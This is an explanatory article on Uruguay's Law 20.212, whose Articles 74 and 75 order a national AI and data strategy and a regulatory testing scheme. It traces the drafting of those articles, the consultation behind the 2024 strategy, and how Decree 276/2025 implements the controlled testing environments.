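# Uruguay's Law 20.212: the budget-law articles on AI strategy and regulation

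## What does the law order, and why is it in a budget law?

Uruguay's Law 20.212 approved the state's accounts for the 2022 financial year. The executive signed it on 6 November 2023. Its 662 articles range from civil-service pay scales to the division of rural land. Articles 74 and 75, which concern artificial intelligence (AI), require the government's digital agency to write a national data and AI strategy for the public and private sectors, send Parliament recommendations for regulating AI by law, and promote controlled testing of new technology.

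The agency is AGESIC (Agencia de Gobierno Electrónico y Sociedad de la Información y del Conocimiento), Uruguay's agency for electronic government and the information and knowledge society. It sits under the Presidency and leads the state's move to digital services. It already had an AI strategy from 2020, but only for public administration. AGESIC wrote it so that state bodies would use AI in public services and in their internal processes.

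Where personal data are involved, AGESIC has to work with the data protection authority, the URCDP (Unidad Reguladora y de Control de Datos Personales). The URCDP enforces Law 18.331 of 2008, which covers personal data held in the public and private sectors. The same law created the URCDP within AGESIC and gave it technical autonomy.

### The yearly accounts law

Uruguay's executive must account to Parliament each year for the previous year's spending. *Rendición de Cuentas* (2024), by the state's planning and budget office (OPP), opens with Article 214 of the Constitution, which gives the executive six months from the end of the financial year to do so. The resulting law, also called the Rendición de Cuentas, approves the accounts and amends budgets and the powers of state bodies. Article 1 of Law 20.212 approves the 2022 accounts, which show a budget deficit of about 86.2 billion pesos.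 The articles on AI follow Article 72, which covers the equipment a car must carry, including a spare wheel, and Article 73, which requires public bodies to publish maps of their administrative boundaries.

Such a law can cover matters beyond the budget because it is, in form, an ordinary statute. Parliament votes on it, the executive signs it, and it can amend other statutes or give a state body a new function. Article 216 of the Constitution is stricter than this practice. It bars budget and accounts laws from including provisions that would outlast the government's term or that do not deal exclusively with interpreting or carrying out the budget. Read strictly, it would exclude Article 74 and the spare-wheel provision.

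Governments have long done otherwise, as AGESIC's history shows. Parliament created the agency in the budget law of 2005. In its explanatory notes to the 2023 bill, the Gobierno de Uruguay cited two later laws that expanded the agency's role. Law 19.996, the accounts law of 2021, made AGESIC responsible for the data in a national population register, and Law 20.075, the accounts law of 2022, gave it functions in digital health. Using an accounts bill also has a practical advantage, because Article 217 of the Constitution gives each chamber 45 days to vote on it, whereas a separate bill on AI could have waited in committee indefinitely.

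### Article 74, paragraph by paragraph

The Presidencia de Uruguay, the President's office, published the text below, which the executive signed in November 2023. Article 74 has five paragraphs.

The opening paragraph gives AGESIC the function (*cometido*) of designing and developing a national data and AI strategy "based on international standards, in the public and private spheres". It names no standards, so AGESIC can choose which to follow. On everything that concerns the processing of personal data, AGESIC must act jointly with the URCDP, rather than just consult it. The Uruguayan government justified this by the URCDP's expertise and its existing role, under Article 34 of Law 18.331, as regulator of automated data processing.

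AGESIC must base the strategy on the principles of equity, non-discrimination, responsibility, accountability, transparency, auditing and safe innovation. The strategy must also respect human dignity, the democratic system and the republican form of government, and include the data protection principles of Law 18.331. These requirements bind whoever writes the strategy, so AGESIC would breach Article 74 if its strategy ignored discrimination. A company whose hiring software discriminates against women would not be in breach of the article, though it might well breach some other law.

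The third paragraph sets a 180-day deadline for presenting Parliament with a report that recommends how to regulate AI by law. Parliament wanted that regulation to aim at ethical development and the protection of human rights "and, at the same time, the promotion of technological innovation". The paragraph does not oblige Parliament to legislate, or even to debate the report.

Under the fourth paragraph, AGESIC *may* set up working groups, advisory committees and other forms of participation to bring in the views of the public sector, companies, universities and organised civil society. AGESIC's web page *Inteligencia Artificial y Datos* lists a strategic committee for AI and data that the agency created under Article 74.

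The last paragraph of Article 74 is the hardest to read. It says AGESIC "shall make" specific recommendations to public and private bodies for developing and implementing "the aforementioned" AI systems, and for overseeing compliance (*la fiscalización de su cumplimiento*). But the article mentions no systems before this, and it isn't obvious who oversees whom. Grammatically, oversight is one of the subjects of AGESIC's recommendations, so this provision probably doesn't make AGESIC a supervisor of AI. The paragraph also leaves intact the powers of the URCDP and of every other public body in its own field. A ministry or company can decline a recommendation without breaching Article 74.

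Article 75 requires AGESIC to identify and propose measures to promote innovation, following the same principles. The article's main instrument is the controlled testing environment (*entorno controlado de prueba*, often called a regulatory sandbox), a temporary, supervised setting where interested bodies can try out a technological project, with some rules relaxed if necessary.

### Counting the 180 days

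Article 74 gives a length of time and no starting point. The calendar offers three candidates. The executive promulgated the law on 6 November 2023; the official gazette carried it on 17 November, according to IMPO's *Aprobacion de Rendicion de Cuentas y Balance de Ejecucion Presupuestal. Ejercicio 2022* (2023) (IMPO is the state's legal publisher); and the law as a whole took effect on 1 January 2024. In calendar days, leaving out the starting day itself, the results are these:

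| Starting point | Date | 180 days end on |
|---|---|---|
| Promulgation | 6 November 2023 | 4 May 2024 |
| Publication | 17 November 2023 | 15 May 2024 |
| General entry into force | 1 January 2024 | 29 June 2024 |

The last reading seems best. Article 2 postpones the whole law to 1 January 2024, except where an article expressly sets another date. Several do, including Article 71, which creates posts in the anti-money-laundering secretariat and takes effect on promulgation. Article 74 sets no other date, so before 1 January 2024 AGESIC had no duty to which a deadline could apply.

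There is an argument for the other side in Article 75. It gives AGESIC ninety days, "counted from the promulgation of this law", to send draft rules on controlled testing to the executive, which makes the deadline 4 February 2024. Article 75 also took effect only on 1 January, so a period can evidently start before the article that sets it is in force. But Article 74, unlike Article 75, does not state a starting point, so it is natural to fall back on the ordinary rule in Article 2.

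AGESIC delivered its report in June 2024, and whether it was on time depends on when the count starts. The report was between four and eight weeks late if the period ran from promulgation. If it ran from entry into force, the deadline was Saturday 29 June, so delivery on any working day that month was on time. Missing the deadline would have mattered little legally, because Article 74 sets no consequence for a late report.

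### What Article 74 leaves out

Article 74 places no binding duty on anyone who develops, sells or uses an AI system. It does not define AI, set penalties or create a new regulator. The law's status as an accounts law does not explain the lack of obligations on companies, because Articles 78 and 79 of the same law, which concern cybersecurity, put AGESIC in a very different position.

Article 78 applies to public bodies and to private ones linked to critical services or sectors. They must protect their critical information assets following AGESIC's guidelines, appoint a person responsible for information security and tell AGESIC who that is, and report any potential incident fully and immediately. They must also adopt AGESIC's cybersecurity framework, as far as their level of maturity allows.

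Under Article 79, AGESIC can require those who fail to comply to bring their procedures into line by a date it chooses. It can also require specific preventive measures, ask for further information and issue a formal warning, depending on how serious or repeated the failure is. Every six months it must send the General Assembly (the two chambers of Parliament together) a list of the offenders and of the measures it took against them.

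Article 79 includes no fine. At worst, an offender receives a warning and is named on a list put before Parliament. Still, AGESIC can impose these consequences for breaches of cybersecurity duties, while on AI it can only make recommendations.

The difference looks deliberate, because the executive drafted both sets of provisions for one agency in one bill and explained them differently in its notes. The Gobierno de Uruguay argued that the new cybersecurity obligations would lack real force without oversight and possible sanctions. It asked for no means of enforcing the AI provisions, which it hoped would give developers, market operators and the public more certainty and improve the country's standing in the field. The executive has since gone further on cybersecurity with Decree 66/2025, which Maneiro, of AGESIC, listed next to Articles 78 to 83 in a presentation for the International Telecommunication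 Union.

AI systems that process personal data in Uruguay must still comply with Law 18.331, whoever runs them. Maneiro's slides list that law under the same heading as Article 74, along with its rules on informed consent, database registration, the rights of the people concerned and transfers abroad. Law 18.331 does not cover systems that work without personal data, and Article 74 adds no binding rules for them.

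### From the bill to the law

The executive sent the bill to Parliament on 30 June 2023, the last day the Constitution allowed. It was that government's final accounts bill, as the Instituto Cuesta Duarte, a trade-union research institute, noted in *Rendición de cuentas 2022* (2023). The AI provisions were then Articles 65 and 66.

The government justified Article 65 in the notes by saying that AGESIC had broad functions in digital transformation but no specific one for a strategy of this kind. AGESIC was already working on strategies for data, AI and cloud computing, and the government feared that the results would carry less weight without a legal basis. It also cited generative AI, the growing risk to people from misuse of their personal information, and insistent demands from civil society. It justified controlled testing on the grounds that no Uruguayan rule provided for it and that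 innovators in other countries already had it.

Presidencia de Uruguay's *Proyecto de Ley*, the bill as the executive sent it to Parliament, covered the AI strategy in Article 65, which was much shorter than the Article 74 that Parliament passed. Under Article 65, AGESIC was to base the strategy on responsible data management and accountability, and to "promote the corresponding regulatory initiatives". The article already included the optional committees and joint action with the URCDP, but it lacked the reference to international standards, the full list of principles, the duty to make recommendations to public and private bodies, and the 180-day report.

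The most important addition is the report. The bill would have let AGESIC choose when to promote regulation, in what form, and before which authority. The enacted text instead requires it to report to Parliament by a set date on regulation by statute. The testing article also became stricter. The bill allowed AGESIC to promote testing environments, with a committee to advise on each project. The law requires AGESIC to promote them, and no project can go ahead without a favourable report from the committee.

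These changes date from between 30 June and 24 October 2023, while the bill was before Parliament, but neither text identifies who proposed them. The parties' positions on the bill as a whole are of little help. On 14 August Galán (2023), in *Rendición de Cuentas 2022*, explained why the deputies of the Frente Amplio, then in opposition, would vote against the bill in general. That was a verdict on the government's record and its accounts, and a party that rejects an accounts bill in general can still support single articles. (The Frente Amplio has been in government since March 2025, so carrying out both articles has since fallen to a party that opposed the bill containing them.)

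The Constitution also limited what legislators could add. Article 215 bars Parliament from making changes that raise spending above what the executive proposed, and under Article 86 only the executive can propose new public posts. Both articles allow legislators to add a list of principles or a deadline for a report. A new AI regulator with its own staff would have needed a proposal from the executive, and the bill contained none.

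Those two limits appear in the veto message of 24 October 2023, in which Presidencia de Uruguay (2023) objected to several articles that Parliament had passed. The objections concerned tax exemptions for newspaper companies (Article 578), part of a rule on what prosecutors may do after leaving office (Article 636), and the licensing of butchers' shops outside the capital (Articles 664 to 666). The executive did not object to Articles 74 and 75. The General Assembly settled the final text on 1 November, and the executive signed it five days later.

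On 2 December 2025, the Presidencia de Uruguay issued the decree regulating Article 75. The decree's preamble repeats the 2023 wording on controlled testing and, word for word, the seven principles of Article 74.

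## How was the national AI strategy made, and what does it commit the state to?

AGESIC began consulting on a national AI strategy before any law required it to write one. In June 2023 it opened a review of its 2020 strategy for public administration. It held the first meeting, whose title already referred to a national strategy, on 28 June, two days before the executive sent the accounts bill to Parliament. AGESIC had held at least six days of meetings by the time the executive signed Law 20.212 in November.

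The result was the Government of Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024* (National AI Strategy), which runs to 2030. AGESIC developed it in five stages, starting with a diagnosis of the country's readiness for AI and a round of proposals from participants. It then wrote a draft, held a public consultation on it, and moved to approval and publication.

### Who came to the tables

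The proposals came from seven "dialogue tables" (*mesas de diálogo*) and from discussion groups with children and adolescents. By the Government of Uruguay's count, more than 300 people took part in the tables. They came from over 40 state institutions, 45 private-sector organisations, 11 civil society organisations and the universities.

The first table met on 28 June and 6 July 2023. Its minutes, the Government of Uruguay's *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* (2023), record each speaker's proposals by name. Participants split into six groups each day, whose totals add up to 92 people on the first day and 82 on the second. About two thirds of the people on the attendance list worked for public bodies. The state insurer, Banco de Seguros del Estado, sent 16 people and AGESIC itself sent 15, together more than a quarter of the list.

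Some participants objected to who had been invited. Romina Machado, of the state insurer, saw little diversity in the group and said that AGESIC should have invited people of other genders and races and people with disabilities. Alejandro Pazos, of Microsoft, noted the absence of 17-year-olds. AGESIC responded at least to Machado's complaint by holding a dialogue table on 5 September with Mujeres IT, a collective of women in technology. The minutes, the Government of Uruguay's *Mesa de diálogo Colectivo Mujeres IT* (2023), present that meeting as partly an answer to points from earlier tables. The strategy's list of participating organisations includes several business chambers but no trade union, although the strategy covers employment.

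The other tables were more specialised. On 22 August AGESIC met about two dozen people from the public administration's AI community, a network of officials who work with the technology. The data table met on 30 August and 13 September, and the Government of Uruguay's *Mesa de diálogo "Elaboración de la Estrategia Nacional de Datos"* (2023) lists four participants from Parliament, which was then considering the bill. A table for the creative sector met on 14 May 2024.

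The strategy reflects the creative sector's concerns. It promises specific rules for the creative industries and a study of the gaps in intellectual property rules, and its list of participants includes associations of authors, performers, film directors, translators and comics creators. These commitments don't stem only from those associations, since Gonzalo Laguna of Microsoft had asked at the first meeting who owns what a model produces.

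### What participants disagreed about

One dispute was over whether Uruguay needed a new institution to oversee AI. Karime Ruibal, a director at AGESIC, wanted a body with powers of control and the tools to use them. Inés Pérez, of the prosecutor's office, thought creating institutions was counterproductive because new units tend to repeat the functions of existing ones, and because attention may later shift from AI to another subject. María Inés Fariello, of the Universidad de la República, also opposed new structures. The final text is closer to Pérez's position. It proposes adding to or adjusting the powers of existing public bodies so they can supervise AI and handle complaints, and it leaves the overall governance model to be decided later.

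Participants also disagreed about how much companies should reveal about their algorithms. Rodrigo Alexandre, of Youth IGF Uruguay, a youth group on internet governance, argued that the state should be held to a higher standard than private firms, because firms have industrial property to protect and disclosure could affect competition. Graciela Romero, of the authority for access to public information, wanted one transparency guide for the public and private sectors, and wanted the state's private suppliers to meet the same terms as its own systems. The strategy partly accommodates both views. Everyone who develops or operates AI should explain its results well enough for the people affected to contest them, but this duty has to be balanced against other rights. Public bodies must also comply with the law on access to information.

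The state banks wanted central direction on data. Alejandro Álvarez said the Banco de la República had brought 22 internal parties into one data governance area, and he proposed a similar committee for the whole state. Representatives of the social security and mortgage banks agreed. Pablo Fleurquin, of the Universidad de Montevideo, disagreed. He said a central team is already hard to run in a large company, and that the state should start with particular uses and advance gradually. AGESIC later set up a committee covering both AI and data, which partly met the banks' request but fell well short of a central office that manages the state's data.

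Two other proposals met little resistance, but the strategy includes only one of them. AGESIC staff, consultants and the women's table raised the idea of a national seal for responsible AI at several meetings. Gonzalo Sosa, of the URCDP, thought that seals help only in some cases, and the strategy contains no seal. Nicolás Serrano, of the central bank, asked for common infrastructure so that public bodies would stop duplicating work. One group recorded in the Government of Uruguay's *Aportes de la Comunidad IA* (2023, minutes of 22 August) suspected that several bodies were buying the same tools without knowing it. The strategy promises central AI infrastructure open to every state body.

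Tax secrecy rules could make it hard for the tax office to use a shared state platform, and the strategy does not deal with them. Carlos Vidal, who works at the office, told the June meeting that the rules oblige it to keep its information in its own data centre and bar it from using the public cloud.

The most persistent request was for precision. Ana Tuduri, of the civil society group Data Uruguay, asked for measurable objectives and a responsible party for every measure. Adrián Rosso, of the national employment and training institute, found the 2020 strategy too general. Javier Barreiro, of the software company IUGO, said that its governance section had never led to anything tangible, and that the new strategy needed named people, resources and perhaps a law establishing who was responsible. Virginia Pardo, of AGESIC, said in the same discussion that the agency wanted a document with broad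 lines of work, which a national plan would then put into effect. The strategy it produced more or less fits that description.

### UNESCO, CAF and the Strategic Committee

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, supplied a method for assessing how well prepared a country is to use AI ethically, which AGESIC applied in the diagnosis stage. CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, supplied a tool for examining whether a country's institutions can govern and sustain an AI policy. Staff of both organisations also moderated groups at the first table.

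UNESCO helped to assess the country and run the debate, and its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics was one of the main texts on which AGESIC based the strategy's principles. Relying on UNESCO is a reasonable way for a small country to get expertise, but it means that the assessment was not an outside check on the strategy. The assessment's timing also limited its use to the public, because the final report on Uruguay came out in October 2024, the month the consultation on the draft closed.

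Within the state, AGESIC coordinated both strategies with the Strategic Committee for AI and Data, which it had created under Article 74. AGESIC publishes the committee's membership and minutes on its website. The committee's full name identifies it as a public-sector committee. The governance group at the July 2023 meeting had asked for a broader advisory body, with members from all sectors and no binding powers. Article 74 would allow such a body. The strategy accepts the principle and promises permanent ways for other sectors to take part, but it doesn't specify through which body.

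### The public consultation and the final text

The draft was open for comment on the state's participation website from 16 September to 21 October 2024. Only seventeen parties replied: six companies or business organisations, six individuals, four civil society organisations and one multilateral body. AGESIC divided their 28 submissions into 78 contributions and accepted 63% of them, or about 49, in whole or in part. The Government of Uruguay does not separate whole from partial acceptance, so it is hard to tell from this figure how much the comments changed the text. AGESIC deferred some of the remaining contributions to a later roadmap.

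The last stage was approval and publication, but the strategy does not identify the act that approved it or the date of approval. The latest event it mentions is the approval of a regional digital agenda in November 2024, so AGESIC cannot have finished the text before then. Not knowing the approving act matters less than it might for a statute or decree, because the strategy creates no duties that depend on its legal rank.

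### Ten principles from seven

Article 74 lists seven principles and adds some values that the strategy must respect. AGESIC reorganised them into ten:

| Principle in the strategy | Closest basis in Article 74 |
|---|---|
| Human wellbeing and sustainable development | None |
| Strengthening democracy | Respect for the democratic system |
| Dignity and human rights | Respect for human dignity |
| Equity and non-discrimination | Equity; non-discrimination |
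| Protection and privacy of personal data | Data protection principles of Law 18.331 |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility; accountability; auditing |
| Reliability and security | None |
| Responsible and safe innovation | Safe innovation |
| Multiple stakeholders | Optional committees and working groups |

The strategy includes everything important from the law, though it no longer treats auditing separately. Its additions reflect the international texts that AGESIC chose, especially the recommendations of UNESCO and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. Article 74 does not define an AI system, but AGESIC adopted the OECD's definition, which is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence real or virtual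 environments.

The strategy's principles "do not create any new legal obligation" beyond those in existing law, although some are worded like rules. For example, a human must supervise the results whenever an AI system makes or supports a decision. Companies should have a process for finding and preventing harm to human rights, and a means of remedying any harm they cause. A bank that lets software reject loan applications with no human supervision would depart from the strategy, but it would break the law only if some other rule applied.

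### Seventy actions and no deadlines

The strategy groups its 70 actions into 12 lines of work under three axes: governance, capabilities and sustainable development. Governance has 20 actions, on institutions, regulation and international work. Capabilities has 18, on infrastructure, data, cybersecurity and talent. Sustainable development has the remaining 32, on the economy, research, society, public management and employment. A plan to adapt the national cybersecurity framework to AI appears under two axes in nearly the same words.

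Many of the actions begin with a verb such as "promote" or "strengthen", and it would be hard to establish that the state had failed to do them. A few would leave something to inspect:

- a procurement policy for AI, covering how public bodies buy and use it;
- a diagnosis of AI in the public sector and a plan for adopting it, with alternative channels so that everyone can still get access to services;
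- a training plan for state employees, with specific provision for legislators, the courts and regulators;
- a study of how AI will affect different kinds of work, including gaps in labour regulation;
- a system of indicators for the state's use of AI.

None of the 70 actions has a responsible body, a deadline, a budget or a target. The action on indicators comes closest, but it only suggests possible measures, such as operational efficiency and public satisfaction with services, and gives no starting values.

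AGESIC left these matters to the roadmap, which is to set deadlines, responsible institutions, specific goals and indicators. Each institution would report its progress every six months through a public monitoring tool, with a review halfway through the strategy's term. The description of the roadmap does not mention money, which is a serious omission because the strategy itself describes investment in infrastructure as a major challenge given the size of Uruguay's economy and national budget. Vidal had warned in 2023 that AI projects would need substantial extra funding because the tax office's budget was already tight.

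AGESIC's approach of pairing a broad strategy with a separate, more easily amended plan has some merit, because AI changes quickly. Gonzalo Arzúa, of the social security bank, had asked for a strategy flexible enough to take up new opportunities, and this approach could satisfy both him and Tuduri. But it works only if the plan follows, and the state had already had trouble carrying out its earlier strategy. Carlos Rocca Balea, from the Chamber of Representatives, told the June meeting that public bodies had never really absorbed the 2020 strategy.

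### The National Data Strategy

AGESIC wrote the companion strategy, the Government of Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Datos del Uruguay 2030*, at the same time as the AI strategy, also under Article 74. More than 120 people contributed, from over 35 public institutions, 12 private organisations, 8 civil society organisations and 6 academic ones. The data strategy treats data as an asset for public decisions and the economy, and applies to the public and private sectors. Its seven principles include data quality, availability and exchange, and privacy and security. Its three axes are data governance, capabilities and infrastructure, and national development, with lines of work on open data, data exchange between systems, and research. It starts from a stronger position than the AI strategy because much of what it needs already exists: a 2008 data protection law, a platform that connects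 public bodies' computer systems, and a national catalogue of more than 2,500 open datasets.

### What the state has delivered

In 2024, before the strategy was finished, AGESIC launched the most visible result in the field, the Observatory of AI in the State (*Observatorio de Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado*). The agency had promised it in the open government plan for 2021 to 2024. The Observatory began with a guide that recommends ways to make algorithms transparent and the results of a first survey of how public bodies use AI. Angie Lecot, of AGESIC, had told the June 2023 meeting that the agency was already working on such a guide.

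The Observatory is narrower than some participants had hoped. In July 2023 the group on ethics and transparency listed a regularly updated map of AI use in the public and private sectors as its top priority. The Observatory covers only the state. The strategy would develop it into a resource centre for every sector, but does not require public bodies to register their systems, so the Observatory's coverage depends on their cooperation. The transparency guide also only makes recommendations.

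Several other projects in the strategy predate it. Microsoft's AI laboratory in Montevideo, which works with the Laboratorio Tecnológico del Uruguay, had already supported more than 70 Uruguayan startups. By 2024 a school programme on computational thinking and AI reached 74% of pupils in the last three years of public primary school. The strategy presents these projects as background, and they are better evidence of what Uruguay could already do than of what Article 74 has added.

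The government that took office in March 2025 was left to carry out almost all of the strategy. The clearest step since then is the 2025 testing decree, which corresponds to one of the strategy's 70 actions, although Article 75 would have required rules on testing even without a strategy. AGESIC has also been preparing rules on the state's use of AI.

Agesic's page on AI and data links to both strategies, the Observatory, the reports of the dialogue tables and the committee's minutes, but not to a roadmap. The six-monthly reports depend on the roadmap, which would give each institution something to report on. The review halfway through the strategy's term, which would fall in about 2027, also depends on it.

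## How does the controlled testing scheme work?

Article 75 of Law 20.212 outlines the scheme for controlled testing environments in six paragraphs and leaves the procedure to a decree. The executive issued that decree, number 276/2025, on 2 December 2025. The decree departs from the law in several places, most importantly on who can relax a rule.

### What Article 75 requires

The text that Presidencia de Uruguay published requires a favourable report from a technical committee before any project can start. The committee must include AGESIC, the URCDP and every public body with specific powers over the project, so its membership varies. The central bank would presumably join for a payments app and the health ministry for a diagnostic tool. The committee may also invite companies, universities, civil society groups and other public bodies to help with the evaluation.

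The project file must contain:

- protocols for running the trial;
- arrangements for oversight and accountability;
- an assessment of the project's impact on personal data protection;
- a plan for dealing with any harm or damage;
- the rules that the project affects;
- its duration, and any exceptions it needs.

The decree can add to this list. If the committee's report is favourable, AGESIC then decides on the conditions and exceptions in a reasoned resolution.

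### The 22-month gap

Article 75 gave AGESIC ninety days, until 4 February 2024, to send the executive a draft of the decree, but set no deadline for the decree itself. The decree came almost 22 months after that date, which doesn't show that AGESIC sent its draft late.

AGESIC's *Comité Técnico de Evaluación de Entornos Controlados Reglamento Interno* (2026), the committee's rules of procedure, states that the agency sent the draft as Article 75 required, but gives no date. No other public record of the date or the cause of the delay has come to light. AGESIC may have met its deadline and the executive may then have failed to act on the draft, or AGESIC may have finished it only in 2025. About 13 of the 22 months fell under the previous government and nine under the present one.

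### The committee

The decree (Presidencia de la República, 2025) creates a standing committee with four permanent members: AGESIC, which chairs it; the URCDP; the Ministry of Industry, Energy and Mining; and the national research and innovation agency, ANII (Agencia Nacional de Investigación e Innovación). A public body that promotes a testing environment is also a member until AGESIC approves the environment. After that, the committee must call the body in on anything concerning the environment. The committee can also set up ad hoc advisory groups with outside members.

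The decree defines the committee's membership more narrowly than the law does. A consumer protection office that has powers over a project but no part in promoting it has a seat under Article 75, but apparently not under the decree. The committee would be wise to invite such a body anyway, since a decree can't remove a seat that a statute grants.

Under the rules of procedure, the permanent members meet every week, mostly online, with at least three of the four bodies present. Each body has one vote and the majority decides. For evaluation reports, though, the rules call for consensus among permanent and temporary members, and a member who disagrees can file a minority report with the backing of its institution. It is not very clear how these provisions fit together. If a dissenting member can only file a minority report, the URCDP can't stop an environment on its own, even one that runs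 on personal data.

### From proposal to trial

Any public body, including the committee's own members, may propose a testing environment. Individuals, companies, universities and civil society organisations can also apply to the committee, but the committee must then obtain the opinion and endorsement of the public body responsible for the matter.

The proposal must analyse the applicable law, give technical specifications, and set out what participants must do and how the organisers will judge the results. It must also estimate how many people the trial could affect and set a duration of no more than two years. Intellectual property questions must be settled beforehand. If the testing environment needs an exception from a regulatory requirement, the body responsible for that requirement must supply its resolution granting the exception, or a draft of it.

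The committee has 60 working days to send AGESIC its report, and can take 30 more if it gives reasons. Under the rules of procedure, this period begins only when the committee has all the information it needs, so a report on an incomplete file could take much longer. AGESIC then approves or rejects the environment. It can approve only if the report is favourable and the responsible body has already granted any exception the environment needs. The decree sets no deadline for AGESIC's decision.

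AGESIC can thus propose an environment, chair the committee that evaluates it and approve the result. The URCDP has technical autonomy but sits within AGESIC, so only two of the committee's four permanent members, the industry ministry and ANII, are institutionally separate from the agency.

Once the environment is approved, those who want to use it must apply to the public body that runs it, which may issue a public call. Applicants state their project's dates, the people and area it covers, the harm it could do, how they would compensate for that harm, and what guarantees they have in place. They must also include a data protection impact assessment "where applicable", a qualifier absent from Article 75. In this round, which has no deadline, the public body tells the committee whether participants meet the minimum conditions, and the committee reports to AGESIC for a second approval.

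Projects are fully public, except for information that the 2008 law on access to public information allows bodies to withhold. AGESIC must list on its website every initiative the committee has assessed, with its purpose, scope, responsible bodies and any results. During the trial, the committee and the responsible body check progress against criteria they announced beforehand. The testing environment closes when its term ends, or earlier if the responsible body decides to close it under the conditions agreed at the start.

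### Who can relax a rule?

Article 75 has AGESIC decide on the exceptions, but under the decree the public body responsible for the requirement grants them and bears full responsibility for doing so. If a ministry refused to relax one of its rules and the rest of the committee thought it should, AGESIC could, on a literal reading of the law, still grant the exception once it had a favourable report, but under the decree the ministry could veto it.

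A decree cannot amend a statute, so an applicant whom a ministry turned down could argue that the law entitled it to a decision from AGESIC. The best defence of the decree is that Article 75 never expressly authorises AGESIC to suspend another body's rules. On this reading, the body with power over a rule grants the exception, and AGESIC then decides whether to accept it as part of a project. AGESIC still makes the final decision, but it does not have to judge questions such as how many nurses an emergency department can safely do without. However, the scheme becomes much less effective when a regulator is reluctant to grant exceptions, and that regulator may be the one an innovator most needs to persuade.

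### Which rules can give way?

Article 9 of the decree bars exceptions that breach statutes or the constitution, and requires them to be consistent with Uruguay's international human rights obligations. Exceptions can therefore apply only to lower-ranking rules, such as decrees, ministerial ordinances and regulators' resolutions. They also "depend on the existing regulation", which probably means that the responsible body must already have the power to depart from its rule.

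Article 75 itself contains no such limit. Applicants must state "the exceptions required", and the article doesn't specify what rank of rule these can cover, so someone could argue that Parliament allowed exceptions to statutes as well. The executive was probably right not to claim that power, because letting an agency suspend acts of Parliament case by case would be a drastic power to infer from so general a phrase. If a statute blocks a project, the remedy is to change the statute. The committee can propose rule changes that would make testing easier, but only Parliament can pass those that need a law.

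The decree also provides for a "special authorisation", a temporary permission that a public body grants on conditions set out in existing rules. A project that needs only this permission does not need any rules relaxed.

### An invented example: a triage model

The following case is invented, including the ministry's rule. A private hospital wants to test a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency, using their symptoms, vital signs and past records. A health ministry ordinance requires a nurse to assign every patient an urgency category on arrival. The hospital wants the model to assign an initial category and a nurse to confirm or correct it within ten minutes.

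The ministry could relax this requirement, assuming that it issued the ordinance, that it has the power to make exceptions, and that no statute imposes the same duty. For twelve months, one emergency department would use the model's category until the nurse had reviewed it.

The ministry could not exempt the hospital from Law 18.331, the data protection statute. The hospital would still have to register its database of triage records, as the statute requires for databases of personal data, and respect patients' rights over their data. If the statute required patients' consent for this use of their records, the ministry could not waive that requirement. The URCDP could not waive it either, because the power to enforce a statute does not include the power to suspend it.

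The hospital is private, so it sends its request to the committee, which asks the ministry for its endorsement. A refusal would end the matter there. In this case the ministry agrees, joins the committee and attaches a draft resolution. Once the file is complete, the rules of procedure produce roughly this timetable:

| Working day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The committee has the complete file |
| 5 | A general meeting picks one member, here ANII, to write the report |
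| 15 | ANII delivers a first draft |
| 30 | The other members finish commenting |
| 45 | A general meeting considers the final report |
| 60 | The committee's time runs out, unless it uses the extension |
| 90 | The extension runs out |

If the committee asks an ad hoc group for advice, for example a group of emergency doctors, the group has 30 working days to give it. Not counting public holidays, the whole evaluation takes 12 weeks, or 18 with the extension.

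The report is favourable, the ministry signs its resolution, and AGESIC approves the environment. AGESIC may know the ministry's plans well by then, because Article 77 of Law 20.212 makes it the ministry's adviser on information technology in health. The hospital now applies as a participant. It submits its data protection assessment, describes the worst likely harm (the model gives a patient with a heart attack a low priority), and explains how it would compensate that patient. The ministry reports to the committee, the committee reports to AGESIC, and the trial begins after AGESIC gives its second approval.

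During the trial, senior doctors rank a sample of patients without seeing the model's answers, and the ministry and the committee compare the doctors' rankings with the model's. If the model proved dangerous, the ministry could close the environment early under the conditions it had set. In this example the model does well, but the exception still lapses after twelve months and nurses go back to assigning the first category, because the decree does not provide a way to turn a successful trial into permanent permission. To keep using the model to assign that category, the hospital would need the ministry to change its ordinance. AGESIC publishes the results, which the ministry could use to decide whether to change it.

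### Data spaces and money

The decree also adds data spaces (*espacios de datos*), which Article 75 does not mention. These are infrastructure for accessing data and building business models on it, under governance rules set in advance. They are meant to let people reuse information that the state and others hold. Public bodies, companies, universities and civil society organisations can propose a data space directly to AGESIC, which may ask the committee for its opinion.

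A data space that would use personal information needs the URCDP's favourable opinion, which gives the URCDP a clearer veto than it has over testing environments. The decree applies the rules on testing environments to data spaces "where relevant" but does not specify whether that includes the two-year limit. The limit would suit a trial much better than infrastructure on which companies are meant to build a business.

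Article 15 of the decree allocates no funds, but it requires AGESIC to agree with the committee's members, and with public bodies that take part in an environment, on how to fund all or part of the projects that need funding. They must publish the source, amounts and method of payment before the environment opens. Article 17 declares the creation and running of approved environments a promoted activity under the 1998 investment law, through which Uruguay gives tax relief to investors. This could matter more to companies than grants, for which no money has yet been budgeted.

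### The scheme in 2026

The committee formally began work on 22 January 2026, 51 days after the decree. Its rules of procedure date from February, well within the deadline. The decree also gave it until 1 April 2026, 120 days after the decree's approval, to publish criteria for environments and data spaces, including their minimum contents, and a protocol with requirements for participants. As of early December 2026, no published copy of either document has been found, nor any record of an approved environment.

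The committee may have finished the documents without publicising them widely. An approved environment would be easier to find, because AGESIC must list every initiative the committee has assessed. The missing criteria could also delay applications, because AGESIC planned to base the application form on them.

The state has also been developing AI projects through the AI for Good laboratory (*Laboratorio de IA para el Bien*), which is backed by the government and Microsoft and was publicly unveiled in March. In October, Barrios (2026), in *Gobierno uruguayo desarrolla ocho proyectos de inteligencia artificial*, reported that the laboratory had completed three projects and had five under way, including work on pest detection and document processing. InfoNegocios' *Soluciones de IA aplicadas a educación, agro, salud y más* (2026) lists AGESIC, the industry ministry and ANII among its partners,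 three of the testing committee's four permanent members. There is no sign that any of the eight projects went through the Article 75 procedure.

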